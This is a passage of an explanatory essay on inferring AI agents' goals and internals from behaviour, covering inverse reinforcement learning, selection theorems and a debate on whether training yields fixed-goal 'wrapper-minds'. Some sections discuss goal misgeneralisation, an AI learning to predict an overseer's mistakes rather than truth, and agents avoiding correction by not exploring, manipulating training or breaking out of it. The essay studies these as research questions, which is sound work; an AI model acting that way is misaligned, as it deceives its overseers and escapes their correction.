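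In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition from the definition of an optimal policy. Let *V*(*s*) be the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in state *s* and follows the policy. If rewards depend only on the state, the agent collects the same reward in *s* whatever it does next, so its action matters only through where it leads. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when, in every state, the expected *V* of the next state is at least as high under the policy's action as under any other.

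Many reward functions meet this condition. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes every action equally good. Multiplying all the rewards by five doesn't change which actions are best. If two reward functions fit the policy, so does their sum. The courier's eight ordinary choices therefore fit a reward for reaching the green door, a reward for reaching the lamp, and a reward for both.

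Some reward functions look quite different but make the same actions optimal. Suppose the courier can enter a middle room and then go through the green door. It gets 1 point for going through the door and nothing for anything else. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the *discount factor*. Going straight through is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 points, and staying in the middle room for ever is worth 0.

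Suppose we give every place a number, called its *potential*: 10 for the middle room and 0 for everywhere else. We then add 0.9 times the potential of the new place to the reward for each step, and subtract the potential of the old one. Entering the middle room now earns 9 points, each further step spent there earns 9 − 10 = −1, and going through the door earns 1 − 10 = −9. Going straight through is still worth 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9, and staying for ever is still worth 9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 9 − 9 = 0. Yet anyone who saw only the new rewards might think that the robot loved the middle room and hated the green door. This method, called *potential shaping*, never changes which route is best, because the additions cancel along every route, apart from a constant that depends only on where the robot starts.

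They do depend on the discount factor. Suppose we keep the new rewards but halve a reward's value for every step of delay. Going straight through is then worth 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 points, and staying in the middle room is worth 9 − 1 = 8, so the robot stays. With the original rewards it would still go to the green door. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved a general result of this kind in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. It applies to agents that choose better actions more often than worse ones, but always with some randomness. An observer who sees such agents pursue the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can recover the reward up to a constant.

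The randomness is useful because it shows how strongly the agent prefers one action to another. If the agent goes north three times as often as east, the observer can calculate the difference in long-run value between the two, on a scale set by how random the agent is. If the agent always goes north, the observer can infer only that north is at least as good as east.

Changing the environment can help distinguish a reward for an action from a reward for its result. After someone reroutes the north corridor to the loading bay, the robot still gets its 9 points if they are for turning north at the start, but not if they are for entering the middle room. However, when the shaped rewards are tied to moves between places and the discount factor stays the same, the additions cancel in every building, so changing the layout doesn't reveal them.

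### When the agent may choose badly

All of this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or at least that its mistakes are random, but people make systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked what an observer can infer about an agent's goal without knowing how well the agent pursues it.

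They write a policy as π = *p*(*R*), where *R* is a reward function and *p* is whatever turns rewards into a policy. They call *p* a planner, but it need not predict anything, so "decision rule" is a clearer name here. Their first theorem is that any policy is compatible with any reward function. They prove it by choosing a decision rule that ignores the reward and always returns π.

At least three pairs produce the green-door planner's policy:

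- Rational: reaching the green door earns 1 point, and the decision rule picks the actions that bring the most reward.
- Anti-rational: reaching the green door earns −1 point, and the decision rule picks the actions that bring the least reward.
- Indifferent: nothing earns any points, and the decision rule returns the same 12 actions whatever the rewards are.

The anti-rational pair produces the same behaviour because its two changes of sign cancel. If −*p* is the decision rule that treats every reward as its negative, then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). In another pair, the robot earns a point each time it does what π prescribes and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This reward function is close to the utility functions that made the twitching robot a maximiser.

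Testing the robot in more situations can't separate these pairs, because they prescribe the same action in all of them. The difference matters to somebody who wants to help the robot get what it wants. A helper should hold the green door open if the robot is rational, but nail it shut if the robot is anti-rational. A policy's regret is the gap between the reward it earns and the most that any policy could have earned. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function.

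### Why simplicity may not be enough

The natural remedy is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Take a program that contains the true decision rule and the true reward. With a short extra instruction to apply one to the other, it becomes a program for the policy. With a few more instructions, it becomes a program for the indifferent pair. If all the added instructions have length *c*, then

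*K*(indifferent pair) ≤ *K*(true pair) + *c*.

The same reasoning applies to the anti-rational pair, which needs only the two changes of sign. Since *c* is small in any reasonable programming language, simplicity favours the true pair over its rivals only slightly, if at all.

They also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than some of these rivals when the agent is a person. A reasonable account of someone's goals has to include which of their choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Nobody has found a simple way to infer goals from behaviour,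 despite a very long search. The paper presents these arguments as mostly qualitative, and they are much weaker than the proofs.

One weakness is that the simplest explanation may still be complex. If a brain contains goals and a process that pursues them, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may have to reproduce both. The indifferent pair would then be slightly longer, because it would add to that program. If each extra bit halves an observer's credence, a pair even 10 bits longer starts out 1,024 times less credible. But the choice of programming language can also add or remove 10 bits, and it may not favour the true pair.

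The argument may also prove too much, since a similar argument would show that simplicity is no guide in physics, which few people would accept. Physicists explain events by applying laws to initial conditions, but they could instead suppose that the initial conditions were empty and that a single law listed everything that would ever happen. Given a short program for the real laws and conditions, we need only a few extra instructions to turn it into a program for this useless alternative. A defender of the result can answer that simplicity is a good guide to both physical events and what a person will do, but that dividing the person's policy into goals and mistakes is a further step. The critic can reply that physicists also need to separate laws from initial conditions, because otherwise they couldn't work out what would have happened under different conditions.

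For the question of control, it matters more that *p* and *R* are mathematical functions, which can be computed in many ways. The shortest program for the decision rule in the indifferent pair might contain a map, a search routine and the green door as a target, instead of a look-up table. The reward of zero would then be a formality. Under that description the robot has no goal, even though its program searches for a way to reach the green door. The two changes of sign can be just as superficial. Many route planners minimise cost instead of maximising reward, and this isn't considered perverse. The result therefore still allows simplicity to favour a planner over an enormous table, but it means that simplicity may not determine which part of the program we should call the goal.

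### Adding assumptions

People often agree when they attribute goals and mistakes to one another. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions include views about what counts as a reasonable choice. The later post *Preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts the preference stance with Dennett's intentional stance. An observer takes Dennett's stance to predict someone, and the preference stance to work out what that person wants so that it can be satisfied. Predicting someone well would then not be enough to show that the observer had found the right preferences.

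A comment under *Reward learning summary* suggests giving more credence to decision rules that earn more reward on average across randomly chosen reward functions. The assumption is that evolution would be more likely to produce rules that are good at getting rewards. If the reward function gives the courier a point for one randomly chosen action in each situation, the rational rule earns 1 point per situation, the indifferent rule 1/4 on average, and the anti-rational rule 0. This would favour the rational pair quite strongly if credence rose steeply with average reward.

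It doesn't rule out the robot that earns points for following its own list. That robot's decision rule is also very good at earning immediate rewards, though its reward is odd. To rule that robot out, we would need a further assumption, such as that rewards are simple and concern results in the world. This may be sensible to assume about an agent shaped by selection, but it comes from a theory of how such agents arise, and the agent's actions can't confirm it.

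Another way to resolve the ambiguity is to look at how the agent reaches its choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, but Bob has been betting confidently, and he would beat her if he held the two remaining tens. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

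If we could read the program Alice is running, we could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. We would still have to know that the quantity labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability. A programmer may have chosen a helpful label, but a brain has no labels, so the observer must work out what each part represents from its connections and effects.

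## What performance and observed choices prove about internals

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about an observer who assumes nothing about how well an agent pursues its goal. Most observers are willing to assume more. They may know what the agent is trying to achieve, or that it succeeds at a wide range of tasks, and several researchers have worked out what this would imply about its beliefs or memory. Some of the results are surprisingly strong, but how much we can learn from each one about control depends on its assumptions and conclusions.

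### Predicting an agent with a known goal

Bellot and colleagues consider an observer who knows an agent's goal and wants to predict what it will do in a new situation. They assume that the agent acts as if it had an internal causal model, a description of what influences what in its surroundings, and used it to choose the best decision for its goal. The observer sees the agent's decisions, their results, and how well each result serves the goal.

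They also assume *grounding*. An agent is grounded in an environment if it assigns the correct probabilities to the outcomes of each decision it could make there. This is a reasonable assumption for an agent with long experience of the environment, but a grounded agent may still not fully understand that environment. For example, a doctor can know exactly how often two drugs work without knowing why, and may then be unsure what they would do for a patient in new circumstances.

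The main example from Bellot and colleagues is an AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe directly. Only types 1 and 4 have good blood pressure. The AI is grounded, so it knows how often each treatment works. A hospital wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues describe two internal models, A and B, that the AI might have. Each cell in the last three columns shows whether the patient recovers on treatment 0, then on treatment 1.

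| Patient type | Good blood pressure without the drug | No drug, both models | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | no | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | no | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | yes | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | no | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share who recover | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

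Without the drug, the two models make the same predictions for every type of patient, so we can't tell from the AI's record which one it has. With the drug, treatment 1 is better under model A, by 0.8 to 0.2, and treatment 0 is better under model B, by 0.8 to 0.4. So even though we know the AI's goal and that it is competent, we can't say which treatment it will choose.

The models agree about types 1 and 4 even with the drug, because the drug changes nothing for people who already had good blood pressure. For the other three types, the record contains no case with good blood pressure, so a model can predict anything from none of them recovering to all of them recovering.

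We can turn this into a general test. Suppose something fixes a variable at a certain value. For each decision *d*, let *S*(*d*) be the share of past cases that had this value anyway and ended in success, and let *N*(*d*) be the share that had some other value. In the new situation, the agent must expect *d* to succeed with a probability of at least *S*(*d*) and at most *S*(*d*) + *N*(*d*). An observer can therefore rule out a decision *e* if some other decision *d* satisfies

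*S*(*d*) > *S*(*e*) + *N*(*e*).

This is Theorem 1 for an agent that has no other information about the case. If the agent also sees something before it decides, such as a symptom, the condition becomes

*S*(*d*) / (*C*(*d*) + *N*(*d*)) > (*S*(*e*) + *N*(*e*)) / (*C*(*e*) + *N*(*e*)),

where *C* is the share of cases that had both the symptom and the value, and *S* is the share that had both and ended in success. The theorem also has a converse. If no decision *d* passes the test against *e*, then the observer can't rule *e* out, because some model that fits all the evidence makes *e* the better choice.

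Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. The medical AI is neither. Among patients who take the drug, treatment 1 may help a proportion between 0.4 and 1, and treatment 0 a proportion between 0.2 and 0.8. The AI's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and its preference for treatment 0 over treatment 1 is at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The observer could rule out a decision only if one of these lower bounds were above zero.

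The record would be more useful if the new situation had been common in it. Suppose 90% of past patients had good blood pressure anyway, and that 70% of all patients had it and recovered on treatment 1, against 40% on treatment 0. Since 0.7 is more than 0.4 plus the 0.1 of patients without good blood pressure, the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0. Watching the agent in several environments can also narrow the range. But if the AI learns that something has altered how blood pressure works and not what the change was, no record can rule out any choice.

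The assumptions can be loosened, but this weakens the guarantees. If the AI's probabilities may differ from the real ones by up to 0.1 in total variation (the largest error about any event), the two guarantees fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. Bellot and colleagues use "internal model" to mean whatever process produces the decisions, and they make no claim about how that process works inside.

### When the observer doesn't know the goal

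In the medical example, the observer knows that the AI wants patients to recover. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI with its own notion of health, which agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of the cases that the official measure counts as recoveries. The guarantees weaken to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer doesn't know how the two notions are related, both fall to −1, which is no guarantee.

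*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the agent has the goal it was trained on. The paper studies how to train an AI to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't check, but one of its lemmas applies to goals in general.

They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both in every training situation. The lemma applies when the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a rival goal whose best policies do very badly by the intended goal in some other situation. By the lemma, if the training process may output any agent that performs optimally in training, it may output one that competently pursues the rival goal in new situations, which is goal misgeneralisation. The courier robot fits this description, with the green door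 as the intended goal and the lamp as the rival.

The proof is easy because it assumes that training is equally likely to produce any of the agents that score equally well. Real training processes favour some of these agents over others. A process with a strong inductive bias towards the green door, for example, might never produce a lamp planner. The lemma shows that optimal performance in training can't establish which goal an agent has, but it doesn't show how often training produces an agent with the wrong goal.

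The paper's example is an AI that labels computer code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer scores the answers, and during training the engineer is always right. The AI might learn to give the correct label or the label the engineer would give. These two labels match throughout training, but they differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

If the engineer does make mistakes during training, in a pattern that the AI can learn, performance is more informative. An AI that predicts the engineer's answers, mistakes included, then scores higher than one that gives the correct labels. Friedl and colleagues prove that every AI that performs optimally must then give the engineer's answers. Optimal performance therefore shows that the AI is predicting the engineer, which nobody wanted, rather than giving the correct labels.

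### The search for a theorem from behaviour to structure

These results treat the inside of the agent as a set of beliefs and a goal. In 2019, Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. A *selection theorem* would answer this by proving that any agent good enough at a given range of tasks must have a given internal feature.

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (johnswentworth, 2022), John Wentworth offered a sharper version, conjecturing that a system that steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. Alex Flint responded in the comments with systems that seem to do this without either, such as a script that waits a day and then takes over computers across the internet through a flaw its author had found. Another commenter replied that the script works only until someone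 fixes the flaw, whereas an agent that could plan would look for another one. Wentworth said he had meant the conjecture to cover only systems that steer robustly but had forgotten to say so.

Flint's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose one agent first works out what the world is like and then plans, while a second starts with some plan and improves it in many small steps. At each step, the second agent samples a few possible models of the world and adjusts the plan in the direction each one favours, giving more weight to models that fit the evidence better. Flint argued that it should end up with the same plan as the first agent. But no model in its memory represents its overall view of the world, and somebody who had only the machine code might find it very hard to tell which part was modelling and which was planning.

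Flint's agent would generally need more computation than the original. He thought it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version has to keep modelling and planning separate. That would be a theorem about agents with limited resources, and we could not apply it from behaviour alone.

In early 2024 Alex Altair led a small team that tried to formulate the question mathematically, and described the result in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. The proposal starts with a class of environments and a class of policies, where each policy has an internal description. (Altair uses "policy" for the whole system that chooses the actions, not just the function it computes.) We run every policy in every environment for *T* steps and measure its overall performance. We then keep only the policies that perform within *ε* of the ideal and have a description no longer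 than *L*.

The hope is that what remains will be agents, in the sense of systems with a world model, a planning module and a representation of values that selects among predicted outcomes. Let *A*(π) be the degree to which a policy π has this structure, with 1 for an ideal agent and perhaps 0 for a look-up table. The desired theorem would supply a function *f* such that every remaining policy satisfies

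*A*(π) ≥ *f*(*T*, *L*, *ε*),

and *f* would ideally approach 1 as the run gets longer, the length limit tighter and the shortfall smaller.

The length limit is there to exclude look-up tables like Block's, which grow exponentially with the length of the run. A program that works out its actions doesn't have to get longer when it runs for longer. For any fixed *L*, a long enough run therefore excludes the full table, although it may leave a compressed version of it, and the compression would then be a kind of structure. (*L* can't be too small either. If it is below the length of the shortest real agent, the limit may exclude every policy that performs well.)

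A length limit does not exclude short rules that happen to work. In a maze without loops, "stay against the left wall" always leads to the exit, and it is much shorter than a planner. Altair's answer is to make the environments so diverse that no such rule does well in all of them. He said he had neither a theorem nor a conjecture, because most of the objects involved, including the degree of agent structure, were still undefined. Some policies might perform perfectly in the limit with no agent structure, and he said he would find a proof of that just as exciting.

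### World models from competence

Researchers have had more success with the narrower claim that a capable agent must have a world model. An early attempt was Conant and Ashby's *good regulator theorem* (1970), which people usually take to mean that anything able to control a system must in some sense be a model of that system. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. The policy counts as a "model" because it assigns an action to each state of the system, but it could assign the same action to all of them. For example, a valve stuck open would count as a model of the weather if an open valve kept a tank at the same level in all weather.

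In 2024, Richens and Everitt studied an agent that takes a description of a change in its environment and produces a policy for the changed environment. They proved that if the agent does well enough across a sufficiently large set of changes, it must have learned a causal model of the environment. Friedl and colleagues point out that this result assumes the agent has a given goal that stays the same throughout.

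The 2025 theorem concerns new goals instead of new environments. Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal as part of its input. A goal may consist of several sub-goals in order, or offer a choice between such sequences. For every goal with up to *n* sub-goals in a row, the agent must succeed at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent. Under these conditions, we can approximately calculate the probability of every result of every action from the agent's policy alone.

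The method is to offer the agent a series of bets about what its own actions will do. Suppose that a push opens a certain sticky door with probability 0.7. We ask a robot to press one of two buttons and then push the door 100 times. It succeeds if it pressed the left button and the door opens at most *k* times, or if it pressed the right button and the door opens more than *k* times. If *k* is 50, a competent robot presses the right button, because the door will almost certainly open more than 50 times. If *k* is 90, it presses the left one. We try every *k* from 0 to 100 and note where the robot switches from right to left, which will be at about 70. We then divide by 100 and conclude that a push opens the door about 70% of the time.

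We have looked only at which button the robot presses, so the information must have been in its policy. If *P* is the true probability, the theorem guarantees that the error of the estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

With *P* = 0.7 and *n* = 101, the error bound is 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that may succeed only half as often as the best possible agent. The guarantee is poor for rare events. If *P* is 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent is 0.0045, more than four times the true probability. An agent can therefore be good at long tasks and know very little about rare events.

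The theorem requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at every goal that depends only on the result of its next action, even when we can infer no limits on the probabilities from its policy. The open valve is an example, since nothing it does has to fit into a longer plan.

The experiments used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that an agent's policy can contain a good model even if the agent isn't reliable at everything.

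Richens and colleagues say they prove that a world model exists in the policy, but not that the agent uses it for planning. We could offer the same bets to a robot that looks up in a table which button to press for each goal, and extract the same 0.7. That robot therefore contains a world model in the same sense as the planner does.

### Agents that forget and agents that are good only on average

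Most real agents see only part of their surroundings, act partly by chance, and do better on some tasks than on others. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves selection theorems that allow for all three. Nayebi's agents bet on whether an event will follow a given series of actions, and he assumes only that they do well on average over a stated collection of bets.

He first limits how often such an agent can bet the wrong way. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8, so a bet on it succeeds 80% of the time and a bet against it 20%. If the agent bets against it with probability *w*, its success rate is 0.8 − 0.6*w*, which is lower than the best possible rate by a proportion of 0.6*w*/0.8 = 0.75*w*. An agent whose shortfall is at most 3% can therefore bet wrongly at most 4% of the time. The limit is much looser for bets that are nearly even, because a wrong bet barely lowers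 the success rate.

Suppose two robots of the same kind are standing in the same corridor. One has passed a sign that makes the next door 80% likely to be open, and the other has passed a sign that makes it only 20% likely. If their memories don't distinguish the two signs, both must bet that the door is open with the same probability *q*. A robot that bets against the odds wins 20% of the time instead of 80%, which is a loss of 75% relative to the best bet. The first robot does this with probability 1 − *q* and the second with probability *q*, so their average loss is 0.75 × (1 − *q* + *q*)/2 = 0.375, whatever *q* is. If a robot's average loss on such pairs is below 37.5%, its memory must distinguish the two signs in at least some of them.

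An agent's good bets don't always reveal its probabilities. The agent should bet on an event whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9, and Nayebi gives environments that call for the same bet on every event even though the probabilities differ. If the tester offers a lottery as an alternative and varies its chance of winning, the point at which the agent switches to the lottery reveals the probability, as the choice of *k* did for the sticky door.

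Other collections of tasks require other features. If the right bet depends on which set of rules is in force, the agent's memory has to track which set that is. If two agents do nearly perfectly on the same bets, and neither remembers more than the confident bets require, their memories must group past experiences in the same way. Nayebi concludes that competence selects for the structure the tasks test, and that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

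### When competence is patchy

The 2025 theorem requires the agent to be reasonably good at every goal up to a certain length. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that any realistic agent meets this condition for very long goals. They prove that for any suboptimal deterministic policy that ignores the past, and any *δ* below 1, there is some goal, perhaps a very long one, at which the policy succeeds less than 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent. Small weaknesses compound, so an agent that does one step 99% as well as possible will do 300 repetitions of it only about 5% as well as possible (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

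Lu and colleagues therefore certify one piece of the model at a time. They choose a single action in a single state with a single result, and build goals whose best achievable success depends only on the probability of that result. If the agent's choices on these goals are good enough, with *δ* below 0.5, its policy determines an estimate with an error of at most

1 / (2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2*δ*)) + *δP*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2*δ*).

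For the sticky door, with *n* = 100 and *δ* = 0.05, this is about 0.017. The agent may know nothing about the rest of the building. A shopping agent, for instance, might need an accurate idea of what happens when it logs in or submits an order, but could be completely wrong about pages it never needs to visit.

However, the tester supplies the true probability, and the procedure checks whether it lies in the range that the agent's choices allow. This is a good way to test whether an agent is right about something we already know, but we can't use it to learn about the world from the agent. Lu and colleagues prove that, outside the certified pieces, any world model we construct to fit the agent's behaviour must differ appreciably from the real environment. So we have no good reason to assume that a model recovered from one set of tasks is accurate everywhere.

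### From a world model to a fixed goal

A wrapper-mind needs the kind of information that these theorems are about, because its outermost loop chooses by predicted results. The theorems therefore weaken one objection to the wrapper claim, that a broadly capable agent might rely on reactions alone and have no knowledge of the world for a planner to use. But an agent that revises its goals after an argument needs the same information, and so does a group of planners that compete for control.

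None of the theorems proves that an agent has a fixed goal. Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem and Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues both assume one. The agents in the 2025 theorem accept a goal as input and must do well at whichever goal they receive. The agents in Lu and colleagues' version must do the same, at least on the goals that certify a piece, and Nayebi's agents accept bets in the same way. Such an agent may have no goal of its own, like a car's navigation system. It could also be a wrapper-mind whose one fixed goal is to carry out its latest instruction, but its ability to handle many goals is no evidence of that.

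Richens and colleagues relate their result to two older problems. Planning works out the policy from the world model and the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from the policy and the world model. Their method works out the world model from the policy and the goals. An observer who has only a record of what the agent did, and can't set its goals, knows neither the goal nor the world model. A courier that goes to the blue door may want to be there, or it may want to reach the green door and be mistaken about where that door is. The observer could infer the goal by assuming the courier's map is accurate, or infer the map by assuming a goal, but the record alone doesn't justify either assumption.

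More basically, theorems of this kind can't establish a wrapper structure because they assume only that the agent's policy performs well. If two agents have the same policy in every situation and for every goal, whatever such a theorem proves about one must also be true of the other. A look-up table can match a wrapper-mind's policy over any period the table covers, so the policy's performance can't prove that the agent has an outermost loop.

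A theorem about structure would have to assume something more, such as a limit on the agent's size or speed, or facts about how training produced it. This is why the length limit in Altair's proposal is so important. But even if somebody proved his proposal, it would not be enough to establish the wrapper claim. Flint's agent suggests that a fairly short program might plan well without separate parts for modelling and planning. And an agent can have a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values and still be able to change those values.

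Tests could provide better evidence of whether an agent's goal stays fixed if they included attempts to change it. Suppose testers give an agent new information and arguments for wanting something else, then score it by its original goal. An agent that still scores almost perfectly must be acting on that goal after nearly all of those conversations, or at least acting as though it were. Ruthenis's informal argument that varied training produces single-minded pursuit of one goal would be stronger if the training included tests like these. But the tests would still show only how the agent responds to the arguments people thought of trying, so an agent that would change its mind on hearing a better argument would get the same score.

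## Arguments that capable agents acquire a fixed goal

An agent's past behaviour can't prove that it has a wrapper structure, but there may be general reasons to expect capable agents to end up with one. The most developed argument is about how training works. Another is about what agents with shifting goals would do once they could alter themselves. Critics of both often point out that people are very capable and still change their minds about what they want.

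### The argument from varied training

Thane Ruthenis made the argument from training in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*. We can put it in five steps:

1. Training corrects an agent when it scores badly on the reward rule R, and the corrections shrink as the agent needs less of them.
2. If the environments are varied enough, every fixed set of heuristics fails in at least one of them.
3. Only an agent that explicitly aims at R keeps succeeding in all of them.
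4. Any other goal sometimes costs the agent reward, so training removes it.
5. Training therefore moves agents towards wrappers that pursue R and nothing else.

Suppose the courier robot starts each day in a different warehouse and earns its reward by getting parcels through the green door. The turns it learns in one building are useless in the next. On some days its battery holds barely enough charge for the trip, so a robot that also likes to visit the lamp runs out of power, and training weakens that liking. Ruthenis used this kind of scarcity to explain why an agent would come to pursue R as hard as it could, acquiring every useful resource.

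He didn't claim that every intelligent being must end up like this. He thought the pressure came from the only known ways of producing intelligence, evolution and training, which both make small local changes that improve performance by an outside standard. He also accepted that planning is slow and that heuristics often do just as well. In his view, agents really do pass through a stage in which they have many values, each active in certain kinds of situations. (Supporters of *shard theory*, which describes agents in this way, call such values shards.)

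He conceded that training may stop halfway, as he thought it had with humans, and that it wouldn't produce clean wrappers. This makes the argument hard to refute with an example, because an agent without a wrapper may not have developed one yet. It also means we can't use the argument to judge how close a particular agent is to developing one.

### Where training comes to rest

Ruthenis described training as, in effect, a search for minds that need no correction. His main critic in the thread, the commenter who had distinguished control structure from goal content, replied that an agent can also avoid correction by ceasing to explore, systematically avoiding rewards, or breaking out of the training process.

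A small calculation shows how the first of these can happen. Suppose a robot turns right with probability *p* and left otherwise, where *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) and training adjusts the number *x*. It earns 10 points for turning right and 1 point for turning left. The average update to *x* is then proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*)(10 − 1).

If the robot turns right half the time, the update is 2.25. If it turns right once in a thousand times, the update is about 0.009, or 250 times smaller. A robot that never turns right gets no update, even though it misses out on 9 points every time.

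Another commenter made the same point, that even unlimited training on a fixed reward rule needn't produce the same result every time. If the rule gives a lot of reward for taking drugs, an agent that always refuses to try them never receives the reward that would have strengthened the habit, so training leaves it unchanged.

Ruthenis answered that training able to produce a general intelligence would have to make the agent curious, because otherwise it would never find strategies as unlikely as inventing technology, and that a curious agent would usually discover the rewards it had been missing. The critic replied that a capable agent also has to be selective about what it explores, since most possibilities yield nothing useful, and that its existing habits guide that selection. The critic imagined retraining a strong chess program with a reward only for sending its king out unprotected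 in front of enemy pawns. Because the program has learned to avoid such positions, it might never earn the reward.

Even if training would leave certain settings unchanged once an agent had them, it may not lead the agent to them. A commenter was willing to grant that, given enough variety, such settings might include ones that optimise R directly, but it doesn't follow that each small update moves the agent closer to those. Training would also make no correction to a collection of shards that wins every training game. Ruthenis asked whether this meant that training in a varied environment never eliminates all errors, and one reply was that, realistically, it never does. Getting a model's errors close to zero on even the text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would be extremely expensive.

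### What counts as varied enough

The critic also suspected that the argument was circular. If a competent agent didn't pursue R, Ruthenis could always say that its training hadn't been varied enough. The claim would then be true by definition and would predict nothing. At first Ruthenis more or less accepted this. He said that ideal training, with complete variety and no remaining errors, would single out R, and that real training approximates this ideal. The critic asked why that ideal was the relevant one.

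Ruthenis then gave a definition that doesn't mention R. An environment is varied enough if the agent's memory can't hold all the heuristics needed there. The warehouse with 60 corridors is an example. In such an environment, the agent has to produce new heuristics as it goes along, so it needs something that generates them.

This makes the second premise defensible, because we can check whether a set of heuristics fits in a given amount of memory. But it shows only that the agent has a generator. Ruthenis argued that the generator must be above the heuristics in a hierarchy, so that it can suppress or rewrite them when a change in the environment makes them counterproductive.

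The critic saw no need for a hierarchy with the generator at the top. One of the agent's heuristics might be "in a strange place, work out how to get back to a familiar one". This heuristic would call the generator and store its output alongside the other heuristics, so the generator could write new heuristics without controlling the agent. The argument requires the generator to be at the top, but Ruthenis was unsure about its place in the agent.

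### Knowing the reward rule and wanting to satisfy it

An agent with some other goal may score well by acting on its knowledge of R, and Ruthenis thought that such an agent would in effect be pursuing R. The critic added that each new training environment gives the agent more information about R, but that this information may only improve its world model without changing its goals. The agent could know the exact code of the reward rule and use this knowledge to avoid further correction.

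Ruthenis argued that an agent can't manipulate its own training until it is already quite sophisticated, and that training has time to shape what it wants before then. He compared this to the long period when humans were hunter-gatherers and evolution continued to act on them. The critic thought the comparison counted against Ruthenis, because after all that time people can use their ability to plan for almost any purpose, and mostly don't use it to spread their genes. A mutation that turned all human planning towards genetic success might have spread if it had arisen, but probably no small genetic change could have had that effect.

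Ruthenis also clarified what he meant by R. He expected agents to pursue the natural goal that the rewards seem to be about, such as winning a race, rather than the reward signal itself. He called this goal G. The critic denied that a reward rule always implies such a goal, because the agent's own behaviour helps determine what gets rewarded. An agent can improve the match between its goals and its rewards by changing its goals, or by staying in situations where its existing goals already lead to reward. Image generators trained to fool a detector often do something similar by producing only the few kinds of picture they are already good at.

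A different objection to the third premise is that explicit planning takes too much computation. One commenter doubted that agents which choose every output by optimising could compete in complex environments with agents that use learned heuristics. The training process probably has far more computing power than the agent, so it makes sense for training to do the optimising and for the agent to store the results. Ruthenis replied that an agent can do both. It can decide to make coffee by planning and leave the muscle movements to habit. This is a good answer, since the definition of a wrapper doesn't require the outermost loop to plan every movement. But if an agent works this way, its wrapper is harder to detect, because its behaviour will look habitual most of the time.

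### Whether competing goals disappear

The longest part of the thread is about a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. Ruthenis imagined a version in which the boat earns a reward only for winning but has somehow also come to value driving in artful circles. In one race, the boat uses its generator to look for better ways to win, and in another, for better ways to circle. Only the first use makes a reward more likely, so only the first strengthens the generator and the habit of using it that way. After many races, the boat has a powerful generator that it uses only to win. It never gets better at circling, and since shorter circles take less time, the circles shrink and eventually vanish.

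The critic agreed that this would happen in theory if training continued until nothing more changed, but said that real training never gets that far. A habit picked up early can persist, and it affects what the agent experiences and therefore what it learns next. A boat that keeps circling in a lagoon rarely reaches the finish line, so it has few chances to learn the benefits of winning.

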